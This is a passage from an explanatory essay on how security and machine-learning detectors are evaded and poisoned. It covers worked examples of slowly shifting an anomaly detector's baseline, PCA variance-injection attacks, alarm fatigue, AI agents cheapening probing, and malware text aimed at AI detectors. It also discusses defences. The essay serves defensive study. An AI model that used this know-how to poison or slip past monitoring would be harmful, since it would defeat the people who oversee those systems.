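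But the only advantage is a delayed alarm. The recording survives, and an unusual garment could help the police identify its wearer. A door contact or motion sensor could still detect the intruder. The pledges to noRecognition suggest that people want a way to avoid cameras, but they don't show whether the clothing works.

The more immediate danger is to the wearer. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) argues that there is no reason to trust these products without serious testing, or to assume that a tested one will still work after a software update. It also warns that people will rely on them by mistake. Someone who would have stayed at home, or covered their face, might go to a protest in a printed shirt and be identified. The article also quotes the defence that wearing the designs is a visible act of resistance, whether or not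 they work. That is reasonable as long as buyers understand that the clothing may not hide them.

### Baggage scanners

Printed patterns are of little use against an X-ray baggage scanner. The colours in its images depend on how materials absorb X-rays, so ink barely changes them. The contents of a bag also overlap in the image because the rays pass through all of them. *X-Adv* (2023), which describes itself as a first step in studying physical attacks on X-ray detectors of prohibited items, therefore uses computation to design objects to put in the bag.

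To test the idea, the researchers built a data set called XAD. They trained DOAM, a model for finding prohibited items, on part of the data and tested it on the rest. The mean average precision for prohibited items fell by as much as 60%, and adding more of the objects strengthened the effect. Because this measure also counts incorrect boxes, the figure doesn't mean that 60% of weapons would get through a checkpoint. The researchers also tested a research model, not a scanner in use at an airport.

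The effect of such an attack would depend largely on the human screener. Suppose the detector normally marks 90% of weapons, an adversarial object cuts this to 30%, and the screener always acts on a mark. The next table shows the share of weapons the checkpoint would catch under different working arrangements.

| What happens to bags without a mark | Normal bag | Bag with adversarial object |
|---|---|---|
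| A screener examines them carefully and finds 80% of the weapons | 98% | 86% |
| A screener relies on the machine and finds 50% | 95% | 65% |
| Nobody looks at them | 90% | 30% |

With these invented numbers, a careful screener makes up for most of the damage. The arrangements differ by only a few percentage points when nobody attacks the detector, but by much more when somebody deliberately defeats it. An airport that measures its performance on normal bags could therefore easily conclude that it no longer needs people to look at every image.

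A screener may also find the adversarial object itself suspicious. Adding more objects to confuse the detector makes the bag look stranger to the screener, who can then open it. And as with any probe of a baggage scanner, the attacker would have to bring a weapon to find out whether the objects hide it.

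## Shifting what the detector counts as normal

Many network and fraud detectors keep updating their models from the events they observe, unlike the cameras and scanners described so far, which keep the same model until somebody installs a new one. An attacker who can't get an act past such a detector may be able to change what it later accepts by *poisoning* the data it learns from.

Operators retrain detectors because normal activity changes. Network traffic varies with the time of day, and a program's system calls depend on the software in use. As the earlier traffic example showed, an outdated baseline causes missed attacks or extra false alarms. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) describes several ways to keep the model current. Some systems rebuild the model from scratch with each new batch of data, and others adjust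 the existing model gradually. Either way, there is usually too much new data for anyone to check by hand.

### A baseline that follows the data

Suppose a detector measures one quantity, such as daily outgoing traffic. Its baseline starts at the true mean and moves 10% of the way towards the average of each period's data. The alarm goes off at 3 standard deviations above the baseline, and the detector doesn't learn from events that set it off. The attacker wants to carry out an act that measures 10 standard deviations above the true mean.

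Write *b* for the baseline and *m* for the period's average, both in standard deviations above the true mean. The new baseline is

*b*′ = 0.9*b* + 0.1*m*

The attacker wants *m* to be as high as possible without causing an alarm, so they place their events right at the alarm level, *b* + 3. If they supply all the data, *m* is also *b* + 3, and

*b*′ = 0.9*b* + 0.1(*b* + 3) = *b* + 0.3

The baseline rises by 0.3 every period, and the alarm level rises with it. After *t* periods the alarm level is 3 + 0.3*t*, which first exceeds 10 when *t* is 24. The act then does not trigger the alarm, and no single period looked unusual compared with the one before.

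Now suppose the attacker supplies only 10% of the data and the rest stays at the true mean of zero. The period's average is 0.1(*b* + 3), so

*b*′ = 0.9*b* + 0.01(*b* + 3) = 0.91*b* + 0.03

Each period, the attacker pushes the baseline up by 0.03 and the normal data pull it back by 0.09*b*. The two cancel out when *b* is 0.03/0.09, or one third. A baseline that starts at zero approaches this value but never passes it.

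| Periods | Alarm level if the attacker supplies all the data | Alarm level if the attacker supplies 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.03 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 3.20 |
| 24 | 10.2 | 3.30 |
| 100 | 33.0 | 3.33 |

By the same reasoning, an attacker who supplies a share *ν* of the data can raise the alarm level to at most 3/(1 − *ν*). They would need to supply more than 70% of the data to get the act at 10 standard deviations through, however long they kept trying.

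An attacker's share of the data depends partly on how the operator divides it. A dishonest employee produces a tiny share of a company's traffic, but nearly all the activity on their own account. A detector with a separate baseline for each account can detect smaller changes in anyone's behaviour, but it gives that employee almost complete control over the data used to set their own baseline.

The attacker also has to know where the alarm level is. An attacker who stays a full standard deviation below it to be safe moves the baseline by 0.2 per period instead of 0.3, and needs 35 periods instead of 24.

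### Kloft and Laskov's bounds

The example is a one-dimensional case of a result in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010; journal version 2012). Kloft and Laskov studied a detector that averages its training events to find a centre and flags any event more than a fixed radius away. The detector keeps *n* events, and each new event it accepts replaces some of the old data. The table gives the furthest the attacker can move the centre, in radii. In the first two rows, *i* counts the attacker's events. In the third, *i* counts all new events, and the shift is an average because chance decides which of them are the attacker's.

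| Conditions | Shift after *i* events | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The detector never forgets, and the attacker supplies all new data | At most ln(1 + *i*/*n*) | None |
| The detector remembers *n* events, and the attacker supplies all new data | *i*/*n* | None |
| The detector remembers *n* events, and the attacker supplies a share *ν* | [1 − (1 − (1 − *ν*)/*n*)*ⁱ*] × *ν*/(1 − *ν*) | *ν*/(1 − *ν*) |

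In the worked example, *n* is 10 and the radius is 3 standard deviations. With *ν* at 10%, the limit is one ninth of the radius, which is again one third of a standard deviation.

A detector that keeps all its past events is much harder to shift because each new event counts for less than the last. The attacker in the example would need at least 94 periods instead of 24. But such a detector adapts ever more slowly to legitimate changes, which defeats the purpose of retraining. Kloft and Laskov also tried replacing the stored event most similar to the new one, which keeps the training data varied. In simulations, the attack still progressed at a steady rate, and with many features it progressed faster than against the simple average.

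These bounds assume a strong attacker who knows the method and all the training data, and who can add events but not change or delete existing ones. The limit in the last row also assumes that normal events are independent and come from a fixed distribution centred on the original baseline. This assumption is awkward because operators retrain when normal behaviour changes. If normal traffic grows, the alarm level rises with it, and the operator may not be able to tell how much of the rise the attacker caused.

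The proof also assumes at first that the detector goes on learning from every normal event, even after the centre has moved away from some of them. Kloft and Laskov then dropped this assumption and added a safeguard. If the false alarm rate exceeds a limit *α*, the system restores a safe earlier model and stops updating. The attacker can then shift the centre by at most

[*ν* + *α*(1 − *ν*)] / [(1 − *ν*)(1 − *α*)]

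With *ν* at 10% and *α* at 0.5%, the limit in the example rises only slightly, from 0.33 to 0.35 standard deviations.

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 real requests to a research institute's web server and 20 kinds of attack. With full control of the new data, the attacker never had to replace more than 35% of the training events. With partial control, they say the attacker needs to control 5–20% of the traffic, and their estimates for individual attacks range from 5.5% to 15.2%. In simulation, the attack with the 15.2% estimate succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

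These shares are far below the 70% in the worked example because the attacks started at most 0.18 radii outside the boundary, while the act at 10 standard deviations starts 2.33 radii outside. Poisoning is therefore most useful for attacks that the detector only just catches. An attacker may struggle to produce even 5% of the traffic on a busy website, but could do it easily on a quiet one.

### When the detector also relearns the spread

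The limit of one third holds only if the detector uses the true standard deviation throughout. Many detectors estimate the standard deviation from the same data as the mean, which can remove the limit.

Suppose the operator rebuilds the model from scratch each period, and the attacker again places 10% of the events right at the alarm level, *T*. The mean of the combined data is 0.1*T* and their variance is 0.9 + 0.09*T*², so the next alarm level is

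*T*′ = 0.1*T* + 3√(0.9 + 0.09*T*²)

The alarm level starts at 3, rises to 4.2, then 5.2, then 6.0, passes 10 at the eleventh retraining, and never stops rising. With 5% of the data, the attacker could not push it above about 4.2. Checking the false alarm rate wouldn't reveal this attack, because a higher alarm level produces fewer false alarms.

In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied this weakness in a detector for large networks. The detector uses *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the main patterns in how traffic on different links rises and falls together. It treats whatever these patterns explain as normal and raises an alarm if too much is left unexplained. An attacker who plans to flood a victim with traffic along one route first sends extra traffic along it in uneven amounts, so that large variations there become part of a normal pattern.

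The researchers added simulated floods to traffic records from Abilene, a US research network with 12 main nodes. The next table combines their figures with those from a short earlier report, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008).

| Poisoning before the flood | What the attacker knows | Floods that evade detection |
|---|---|---|
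| None | – | About 4% |
| 4% extra traffic for one week | Current traffic where they enter the network | About 8% |
| 10% extra traffic for one week | Current traffic where they enter the network | 24% |
| 10% extra traffic for one week | All traffic on the network, including future traffic | 38% |
| Extra traffic growing by 5% a week for three weeks | Not stated | 50% |

To find the limits of the attack, Rubinstein and colleagues included the case where the attacker knows the network's future traffic, which no real attacker would. They noted that adding 30% more traffic to reach a 90% evasion rate would probably give the attacker away.

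The slow version is called a *Boiling Frog* attack, after the folktale about a frog that doesn't notice its water heating up. The detector retrains every week and discards whatever it flagged the week before, so a sudden burst might never enter the training data. Small weekly increases do enter it, and each one shifts what the detector counts as normal, so it accepts a further increase the next week.

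In their 2009 paper, Rubinstein and colleagues tested this slow version on simulated traffic with no long-term changes. The six months of real records varied so much that the detector didn't work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. They argue that steady traffic is the easy case for a detector, so failing there is strong evidence against it. That seems right about the detector, but it is less clear that a real attacker could carry out a three-week plan on a network whose traffic keeps shifting.

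Their replacement, ANTIDOTE, measures spread by the *median absolute deviation*, the median distance of the data points from their median. A few extreme values hardly affect it. In the worked example, with 10% of the data poisoned, an alarm level based on the median and this measure of spread would not rise above about 3.6, no matter how often the operator retrained.

In the Abilene tests, moderate poisoning made the original detector perform little better than chance, while ANTIDOTE performed much better on almost every route. Without poisoning, the two had similar rates of missed attacks and false alarms. The result is encouraging, but the attacks exploited the original detector's reliance on variance, so the tests don't show how ANTIDOTE would perform against an attack designed for it.

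### Newer detectors that keep learning

Recent systems learn continually and use far larger models, but they face the same basic difficulty. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes changing data as a permanent feature of attack detection, caused partly by attackers. A detector that adapts to every change will therefore adapt to some attacks.

Poisoning lasts longer in some designs than in others. In the moving-baseline example, the influence of any one period fades by 10% with each new period, so only about 8% remains after 24. Neural networks that learn continually tend to lose what they learned about old attacks, and many designers prevent this by storing examples and training on them again at every update. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that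 the system relies on this store at every future update, so a single corrupted example can keep doing damage for as long as it is stored.

Monitoring the data for changes is also an unreliable way to detect poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested detectors for networks of connected devices while an attacker switched the labels on training examples. The monitor raised alarms, but they did not clearly coincide with the altered labels. Training the model on deliberately manipulated examples, a common defence, didn't consistently help either. Switching labels requires access to the labels or to the people who assign them, which Kloft and Laskov's attacker did not have.

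Some detectors label their own training data instead of relying on people to do it. *ADAPT* (2025), a malware detector of this kind, learns from its own predictions about new programs. The paper says such methods may resist random labelling errors but calls defending them against targeted poisoning an open challenge. *METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an intrusion detector designed to adapt without learning malicious behaviour. The detector tracks suspicious states as it learns, so that it doesn't simply come to treat activity connected with them as normal.

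*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) classifies attackers by how many rounds of training they poison and how much they change each time. It proves that a defence that checks each round against others will eventually converge on the right model, provided that the share of poisoned rounds shrinks towards zero. This long-run guarantee doesn't rule out an intruder who poisons 24 rounds and then strikes. Those rounds become a negligible share of the total over a long enough period, but the intruder only needs the model to be wrong on the day of the attack.

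### Wearing down the people who respond

An attacker can also change the effective alarm level by influencing the people who receive the alarms. Kloft and Laskov mention attackers who send so much nonsense that the false alarms force the operator to switch the system off. Poisoning the training data can have the same effect. In Rubinstein's thesis, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, an attacker raised a spam filter's false alarm rate to 40% by supplying 1% of its training messages and filling them with ordinary words. People who keep finding their real mail in the junk folder will probably stop using the filter.

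Operators who keep the system running may raise the alarm threshold. In the first section's traffic example, raising it from 160 to 180 would cut the chance of catching an intruder within a month from near certainty to 50%, if the intruder adds 40 units a day. This lowers the chance of being caught as much as halving the extra traffic would, and the intruder doesn't have to tamper with the training data.

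Staff may also leave the threshold alone but investigate fewer alarms. If a detector catches 90% of intrusions and a guard ignores half the alarms, only 45% of intrusions lead to an investigation. A perfect detector would raise that to only 50%. Axelsson's evidence that people lose faith in unreliable alarms came from industrial operators, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a guard or security analyst would lose faith, or how many false alarms an attacker would have to cause.

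A burglary in Athens shows how this might work, though accounts differ on how the guards responded to the alarms. Early on 9 January 2012, a thief stole a Picasso, a Mondrian and a sketch by Guglielmo Caccia from Greece's National Gallery during a staff strike. According to the police account in Dawn's *Picasso stolen from Athens National Gallery* (2012), alarms at several entry points had distracted the guard earlier in the evening, but he found nobody when he investigated. *Picasso Works Stolen From Greece's Largest Art Museum* (Boettcher, 2012), an ABC News report, says that the repeated alarms led guards to disable at least one of them, which gave the thieves an easy way in.

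According to Dawn, a Greek government inspector's report found that the burglar had repeatedly set off an alarm at an unlocked door to divert security. Dawn's summary doesn't mention guards switching anything off. In 2021 a builder confessed to the theft. DW's *Stolen Picasso recovered from Greek gorge* (2021) reports that he had allegedly watched the gallery for six months to learn the guards' routines.

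If guards did disable an alarm, this is a clear case of false alarms weakening a security system. Otherwise it looks more like a diversion. The guard told police that when an alarm sounded shortly before 5 a.m., he saw someone running from the building and gave chase, so he was still responding to alarms. The inspector also found that dead or missing batteries tended to set off false alarms at the gallery. The guard could therefore have blamed the batteries for every alarm that night, including those the burglar caused.

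## How often real intruders attack the model

Researchers carried out most of the attacks on learned detectors described so far, often on models they had trained themselves. Criminals also get past detectors, but they may do so without studying the model or even knowing it exists.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. A *gradient* measures how much a detector's score would change if each feature changed slightly. Thys and colleagues used gradients to compute their printed pattern. Apruzzese's group, which included researchers at Norton and Meta, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI. They found no incident in which anyone had used gradients or a specially computed input to fool a model. The paper came out of a seminar in July 2022, where participants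 from industry told academics that "real attackers guess".

### Phishing pages, spam and a contest

The group also obtained data from a security company's working phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake web pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so a person had to judge them. The vast majority fell in a weak area of the model because they were unlike anything in its training data, and making such pages requires no knowledge of the model. When the researchers examined a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that phishers had used for decades.

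Later accounts describe the same evidence differently. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, call the 9,000 pages evasions. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites them as a sign that attackers are turning to adversarial machine learning, while noting that real attackers rely on their knowledge of phishing. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records that phishing pages with altered logos got past the visual similarity check but other components flagged them.

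The disagreement is partly about what counts as evading the detector. Draganovic and colleagues explain that such a detector has two thresholds. It blocks a page that scores above the upper one, accepts a page that scores below the lower one and sends anything in between to a person. A page in the middle has evaded automatic blocking, but the company may still catch it.

A phishing page also has to fool its victim. Draganovic and colleagues describe most of the pages the company gave them as poorly made. They showed a selection to 126 people without saying that the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including computing experts, but most participants easily recognised others as fake.

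Guessing also works when attackers try to use few queries. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past detectors they could not inspect. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on what they already knew about phishing. The winners did better by the usual academic measure, the number of queries, but a criminal might prefer to use 288 more and finish sooner. The contest was a research demonstration, and it gave the teams feedback that attackers would not get from many real systems.

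Facebook's spam detector has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries, and few events reach the deep learning in the bottom layer. The final decision depends on several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer whose post disappears can't easily tell what triggered the removal.

Apruzzese and colleagues found that 88 of the 1,549 papers presented at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 were about adversarial machine learning. Of those 88, 78 considered only deep learning, three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

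Two more recent papers, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), repeat the claim that no attacker is known to compute gradients. Both cite Apruzzese and co-authors for this, so they add little independent evidence. That group qualified its own paper's title on a conference poster, writing that real attackers may compute gradients after all, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

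### What a network intruder can realistically know

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2022) examines what an intruder who already controls at least one computer inside an organisation could learn about the organisation's network detector, or do to it.

| What an attack might require | How realistic it is |
|---|---|
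| Reading or changing the training data | Unlikely, because the data are well protected or belong to an outside supplier |
| Knowing the features | Partial knowledge is likely, since network detectors measure similar things; full knowledge is hard to get |
| Knowing the trained model | Unlikely |
| Seeing the detector's reactions | Difficult, because alarms go to the security staff |
| Changing real traffic | Realistic for traffic the intruder controls |
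| Changing feature values directly | Very unlikely, because the intruder would have to control part of the detector |

An intruder can learn something about the detector from which traffic it blocks, if it blocks automatically, or by buying the same product and testing it privately. But the private copy may have different settings, and the intruder would need traffic resembling the target's to test it. Queries on the real network create extra suspicious traffic that other defences may detect. Spreading them over days or weeks makes them less conspicuous but gives staff more time to find the intruder.

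The most realistic attacker therefore knows some of the features, changes real traffic and gets no feedback. Most published experiments have studied other kinds of attacker. The survey in the same article lists 39 attack scenarios published up to March 2021. The attacker knew the trained model completely in 18 of them and changed real traffic in only five. Only one scenario, from a 2019 study by Aiken and Scott-Hayward, matches the realistic attacker on every point. Even with these limits, the attack reduced the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%.

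Apruzzese and colleagues seem too dismissive of poisoning. They argue that an intruder can't rely on it when a detector retrains on new traffic, because the intruder can't check which events the operator uses for training. But the slow attack that Rubinstein and colleagues tested only requires the intruder's extra traffic to enter the training data, even if the intruder can't confirm that it did. Without confirmation, though, the intruder won't know when it is safe to begin the main attack.

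Intruders can test a detector freely if it runs on their own computer, but not if they have to query it on somebody else's server. The article describes a research attack on the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser. The filter ran on the user's computer, so the researchers could test as many pages as they liked and see every result. They worked out much of how the model operated, then lowered a malicious page's score from 0.99 to 0.45.

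### Research demonstrations and criminal uses

In July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to disguise malicious files from Cylance, an antivirus product that ran on customers' computers and used a neural network. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that the method worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested. Cylance put the success rate at 50%. The centre, which publishes warnings about software flaws, considered the difference unimportant because an unskilled attacker could find a working disguise with little effort at either rate.

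Cylance issued an update within three days and said it had fully fixed the problem. The centre was less confident because it expected attackers to be able to exploit the model's remaining features with similar tricks. The attack was a research demonstration, and the centre warned of what criminals could do with the method but reported no criminal use. The Proofpoint case is similar in that respect, but there is much better evidence that Cylance's product itself failed.

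MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, marks each case in ATLAS as an exercise or an incident. The table lists some of the cases that involve security detectors or identity checks.

| Case | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial face identification service, 2020 | Research demonstration | MITRE's own team misled the service in a physical test |
| Kaspersky malware detector, 2021 | Research demonstration | The company's researchers got most of their altered files past it |
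| Face check in mobile apps, 2024 | Research demonstration | Testers from iProov, a security company, got past it with altered images |
| Unemployment claims in California, 2020–21 | Criminal use | One man received at least $3.4 million |
| Phishing pages with altered logos, 2022 | Criminal use | The pages passed one component, but others flagged them |
| ProKYC, 2024 | Criminal tool on sale | Researchers found sellers offering fake identities to get past financial companies' checks |
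| Skynet malware, 2025 | Prototype by an unknown author | Text aimed at AI malware detectors had no effect on the models that researchers tested |

The word "incident" covers very different things. The California case is a completed crime with a conviction, while Skynet was an unfinished program that didn't work. For ProKYC, MITRE describes how a buyer could use the tool but doesn't say how many frauds succeeded. Still, the fact that the tool is on sale suggests that its seller expects customers, which a laboratory demonstration can't show.

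The California fraud also did not require knowing a model's weights. The man used stolen identities and forged licences that carried photographs of himself in disguise. ID.me, the identity-checking company, compared each licence with a new photograph. The face comparison was correct, since both showed the same man, but the company wrongly accepted the licences as genuine.

He filed at least 180 claims, and dozens succeeded. He could have learned something about the checks from each claim, as he would from a query, but MITRE doesn't record whether he changed his approach after a rejection. He was sentenced to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

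### The Louvre theft

The Louvre jewel theft of 19 October 2025 shows how much a security system can miss for reasons unrelated to statistics. Three days later, the museum's director, Laurence des Cars, told the French Senate that the only camera on the side of the Apollo Gallery where the thieves broke in faced west and didn't cover the balcony they used (RNZ, 2025). According to DW, she also said that the ageing outdoor cameras left parts of the building uncovered.

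An official inquiry contradicted part of this account in December. Its head, Noël Corbin, told senators that an outdoor camera had clearly recorded the thieves arriving and leaving, according to The Culture Newspaper's *Louvre heist was filmed live but the guards weren't watching*. A guard zoomed in only after they had gone. The Pulse of NH's *French watchdog details uncertainty over Louvre security cameras during heist* reports that a camera inside the gallery also showed the spot where the thieves were breaking in, but nobody was watching the feed.

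Good Morning America reports that the Louvre's control room had too few screens to show every camera at once. Nashua Telegraph's *Louvre thieves escaped with just 30 seconds to spare, Senate inquiry finds* (2025) adds that only one of the two cameras covering the break-in point worked and the police first went to the wrong place. Corbin estimated that guards or police missed the thieves by about 30 seconds.

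None of these reports of the testimony and findings mentions a learned model. They attribute the failure to poor camera coverage, too few screens, missed warnings and a slow response, any of which could have helped the thieves whether or not the museum used such a model. Smithsonian Magazine's *Louvre robbers escaped with less than a minute to spare* reports that a 2019 audit had identified the balcony as a threat. Corbin said that the museum could have avoided the theft by following the audit's recommendations.

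The reports do not establish whether the thieves knew about the gaps in the surveillance. Many burglars say they act on opportunity, and these thieves may only have seen that the balcony was easy to reach. Software monitoring the indoor feed might have alerted the guards sooner, but detecting people would not have been enough in a gallery full of visitors. It would have had to recognise a break-in.

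### Whether AI agents make probing cheaper

An *AI agent* is a language model that plans and carries out a series of steps using software tools. It could take over much of the work that academic query counts leave out. A practitioner quoted on Apruzzese and colleagues' poster said that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious trait in common, not calculating an evasive input. Agents that write software well should reduce that cost.

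How much this helps the attacker depends on what each alarm costs them. Suppose an attack takes 320 queries, as the winning entry in the phishing contest did. A person whose time is worth $60 an hour spends five minutes on each query, while an agent does the same work for 10 cents a query. Half the queries set off an alarm, and in one version of this example, the attacker loses a $50 account each time.

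| Situation | Cost with a person | Cost with an agent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private copy of the detector, where alarms cost nothing | $1,600 | $32 | 98% |
| Live system, where each alarm costs $50 | $9,600 | $8,032 | 16% |

The prices are invented, but the two rows would still differ with many other prices. Agents should help attackers most against products they can install and test privately, such as antivirus software. They help much less if each alarm has serious consequences, and not at all if the detector gives no feedback. An agent that guesses better could also need fewer queries, which would lower both costs.

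Attackers have used language models in recorded intrusions, but not yet for this purpose. In 2025, Ukrainian authorities reported malware called LAMEHUG, which they attributed to the Russian state-backed group APT28. The malware used a language model to write commands for the computers it had infected. MITRE notes that newly written commands may be harder to detect, but doesn't describe the malware testing a detector and learning from the reaction. In another 2025 case, intruders who had been inside a system for months hid their communications in traffic to an OpenAI service. This is closer to mimicry and didn't require the AI model to plan anything.

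A test in which an agent breaks into a network provides little evidence about probing unless the network has a working detector and people who respond to its alarms. Without them, the agent can act conspicuously without being caught. In a useful test, the testers would count the alarms, let the staff block the agent, and compare the resources it uses with those a skilled person uses against the same defences.

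### Why the records give no reliable rate

Publicly known cases are not enough to calculate how often intruders attack the model. An intruder who evades a detector triggers no alarm, so the victim may never learn of the intrusion. Even the 9,000 phishing pages are a skewed sample, because they reached a human reviewer only when the detector was uncertain about them. A page it confidently accepted would not have been queued for review, so the most successful evasions are the most likely to be missing.

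Suppose 100 of 1,000 intrusions involve a careful attack on the model and 900 use simpler methods. If investigators work out what happened in 2% of the careful cases and 20% of the simple ones, they record 2 careful attacks and 180 simple ones. Careful attacks then make up about 1% of the record, although they are 10% of the intrusions.

Investigators also need to know what to look for. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* cites a 2022 survey in which only 28.7% of machine-learning practitioners said they knew about adversarial machine learning. Investigators may not be able to tell from a disguised file whether its author calculated the changes or guessed them. Apruzzese and colleagues call for research on how to distinguish the two.

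A catalogue of known incidents will overrepresent attacks like the California fraud relative to quiet intrusions. Fraud leaves money missing, so somebody usually has a reason to investigate, while a spy who copies files without removing them may give nobody a reason to look. Interviews with convicted intruders, like those with burglars, could fill in some details but would miss the intruders nobody caught.

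Published research errs in the other direction, overstating how often attacks work. If 20 groups each try an attack that has a 5% chance of working, one will succeed on average, and readers may hear only about that one. Projects also select among their own results, as when noRecognition reported the best pattern from millions of tests. Researchers also choose detectors they can get hold of, which are often the ones that give an attacker the most freedom.

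## Defences and what they cost

To exploit a blind spot, an attacker needs some way to find it, a detector that doesn't change too soon and an altered attack that still works. A defence can make any of these harder to get, but it also has drawbacks for the operator, often lower accuracy or more false alarms.

### Limiting feedback

The simplest defence is to reveal less, for example by withholding confidence scores. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (Kumar and Mehta, 2017) calls this an obvious response to the model-copying attacks of Tramèr and colleagues. Withholding the scores raised the number of queries needed by up to 100 times but did not stop the copying. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) notes that attacks on image models that see only the final label may need tens of thousands of very similar queries.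 Hiding scores therefore slows attackers down and makes their probing easier to notice.

The drawback is that honest users get less help understanding a decision. The detector need not get worse, as Proofpoint said of its spam filter.

An operator can also delay the detector's reactions or release them in batches, which forces the attacker to either search slowly or set off more alarms. The earlier binary search over 10,000 steps needed about 14 queries, each depending on the answer to the last. If the detector reacts only once a day, that search takes two weeks. The attacker can finish in two days by sending 99 evenly spaced queries on the first day and 99 more on the second, but should then expect about 99 alarms instead of seven.

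Delay is a poor response to real attacks, because an intruder left alone for a day can copy many files. It works better against probes, which do little harm themselves. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras suggest waiting for a few more queries before banning a prober's address, so that the prober can't tell which query gave them away.

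### When secrecy helps

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key remains secret. An army can change a key overnight, but replacing a whole system takes years. Security engineers have since applied the principle far beyond ciphers.

A learned detector's decisions can reveal its rule. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a detection rule from data, an attacker who sees enough of the rule's decisions can efficiently learn a close copy. Those decisions are labelled data, and at least one rule of the right type, the detector's own, fits them perfectly, so a learning method that was good enough for the defender will find a rule close to it. In their tests on the Enron email collection,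 the more effective of two learning methods also produced the spam filter that was easier to copy.

The proof assumes that the attacker sees decisions on plenty of ordinary events. A network intruder often sees none, in which case secrecy is valuable. The proof also concerns only average agreement between the copy and the detector, and a copy can match the detector on nearly all events without reproducing most of its mistakes.

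Secrecy is most dependable when the operator can easily change the secret, such as the guard's daily position in the patrol example or a threshold drawn at random each morning. Hiding the whole design is riskier because one leak can leave the system exposed for years. It also keeps out independent testers who might find a blind spot before an attacker does.

### Randomising the decision

Vorobeychik and Li also asked when a defender with two detectors should switch between them at random. Suppose the defender uses the first with probability *p* and the second otherwise, and the two disagree on a share Δ of events. The attacker has prepared an event that one of them is certain to miss. If the defender happens to use the other one, the model assumes that the attack still succeeds with probability 1 − Δ. The chances of success are then

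targeting the first detector: *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ)

targeting the second detector: (1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − Δ)

and the attacker picks the larger. The defender does best with *p* = 1/2, which makes both equal to 1 − Δ/2. The even split is best even if one detector is much more accurate than the other, which Vorobeychik and Li found surprising.

The protection is small if both detectors are accurate. Two detectors with error rates of 5% and 10% can disagree on at most 15% of events, because at least one must be wrong whenever they disagree. The targeted attack therefore succeeds at least 92.5% of the time, compared with 100% against a single known detector. The error rate on ordinary events also rises by half, from 5% with the better detector alone to 7.5%.

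That may be too pessimistic, because Δ describes disagreement on ordinary events and the attacker's event is not ordinary. Zhang and colleagues measured how often disguised attacks on one neural network also evaded another. Only 22% of the attacks that evaded one simple network also evaded a second network of a different design, but 70% of the attacks designed for the second also evaded the first. If a defender used each network half the time, an attacker who can always evade the network they target would target the second and succeed 85% of the time.

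For indiscriminate attacks, such as mass-mailed spam, Vorobeychik and Li reached nearly the opposite conclusion. An attacker who doesn't tailor each event to a particular detector gains little from knowing which detector is in use, so the defender should usually use the more accurate one. They point out that real attacks fall between the two extremes.

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports a similar all-or-nothing rule for an attacker who tailors a small change to each event. Suppose the attacker can evade detector A on 60% of events and detector B on 50%, and that on 30% of events they can evade either detector but not both with the same change. Using each detector at random half the time then lowers the attacker's success rate to (60 + 50 − 30)/2 = 40%, compared with 50% for B alone. If only 5% of events are of this kind, the attacker succeeds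 52.5% of the time and B alone is better. Attackers can also plan for the switching. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) describes attacks designed against a whole set of models from which the defender picks at random, with proofs that these attacks are close to the best possible under certain conditions.

A defender with only one detector can randomise its threshold. The usual method picks the single threshold with the lowest expected loss. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Lisý and colleagues argue that this is optimal only if no attacker is actively avoiding detection. Using error rates from a network intrusion detector, they found that choosing randomly among several thresholds forced a rational attacker into less efficient attacks and substantially lowered the defender's expected loss.

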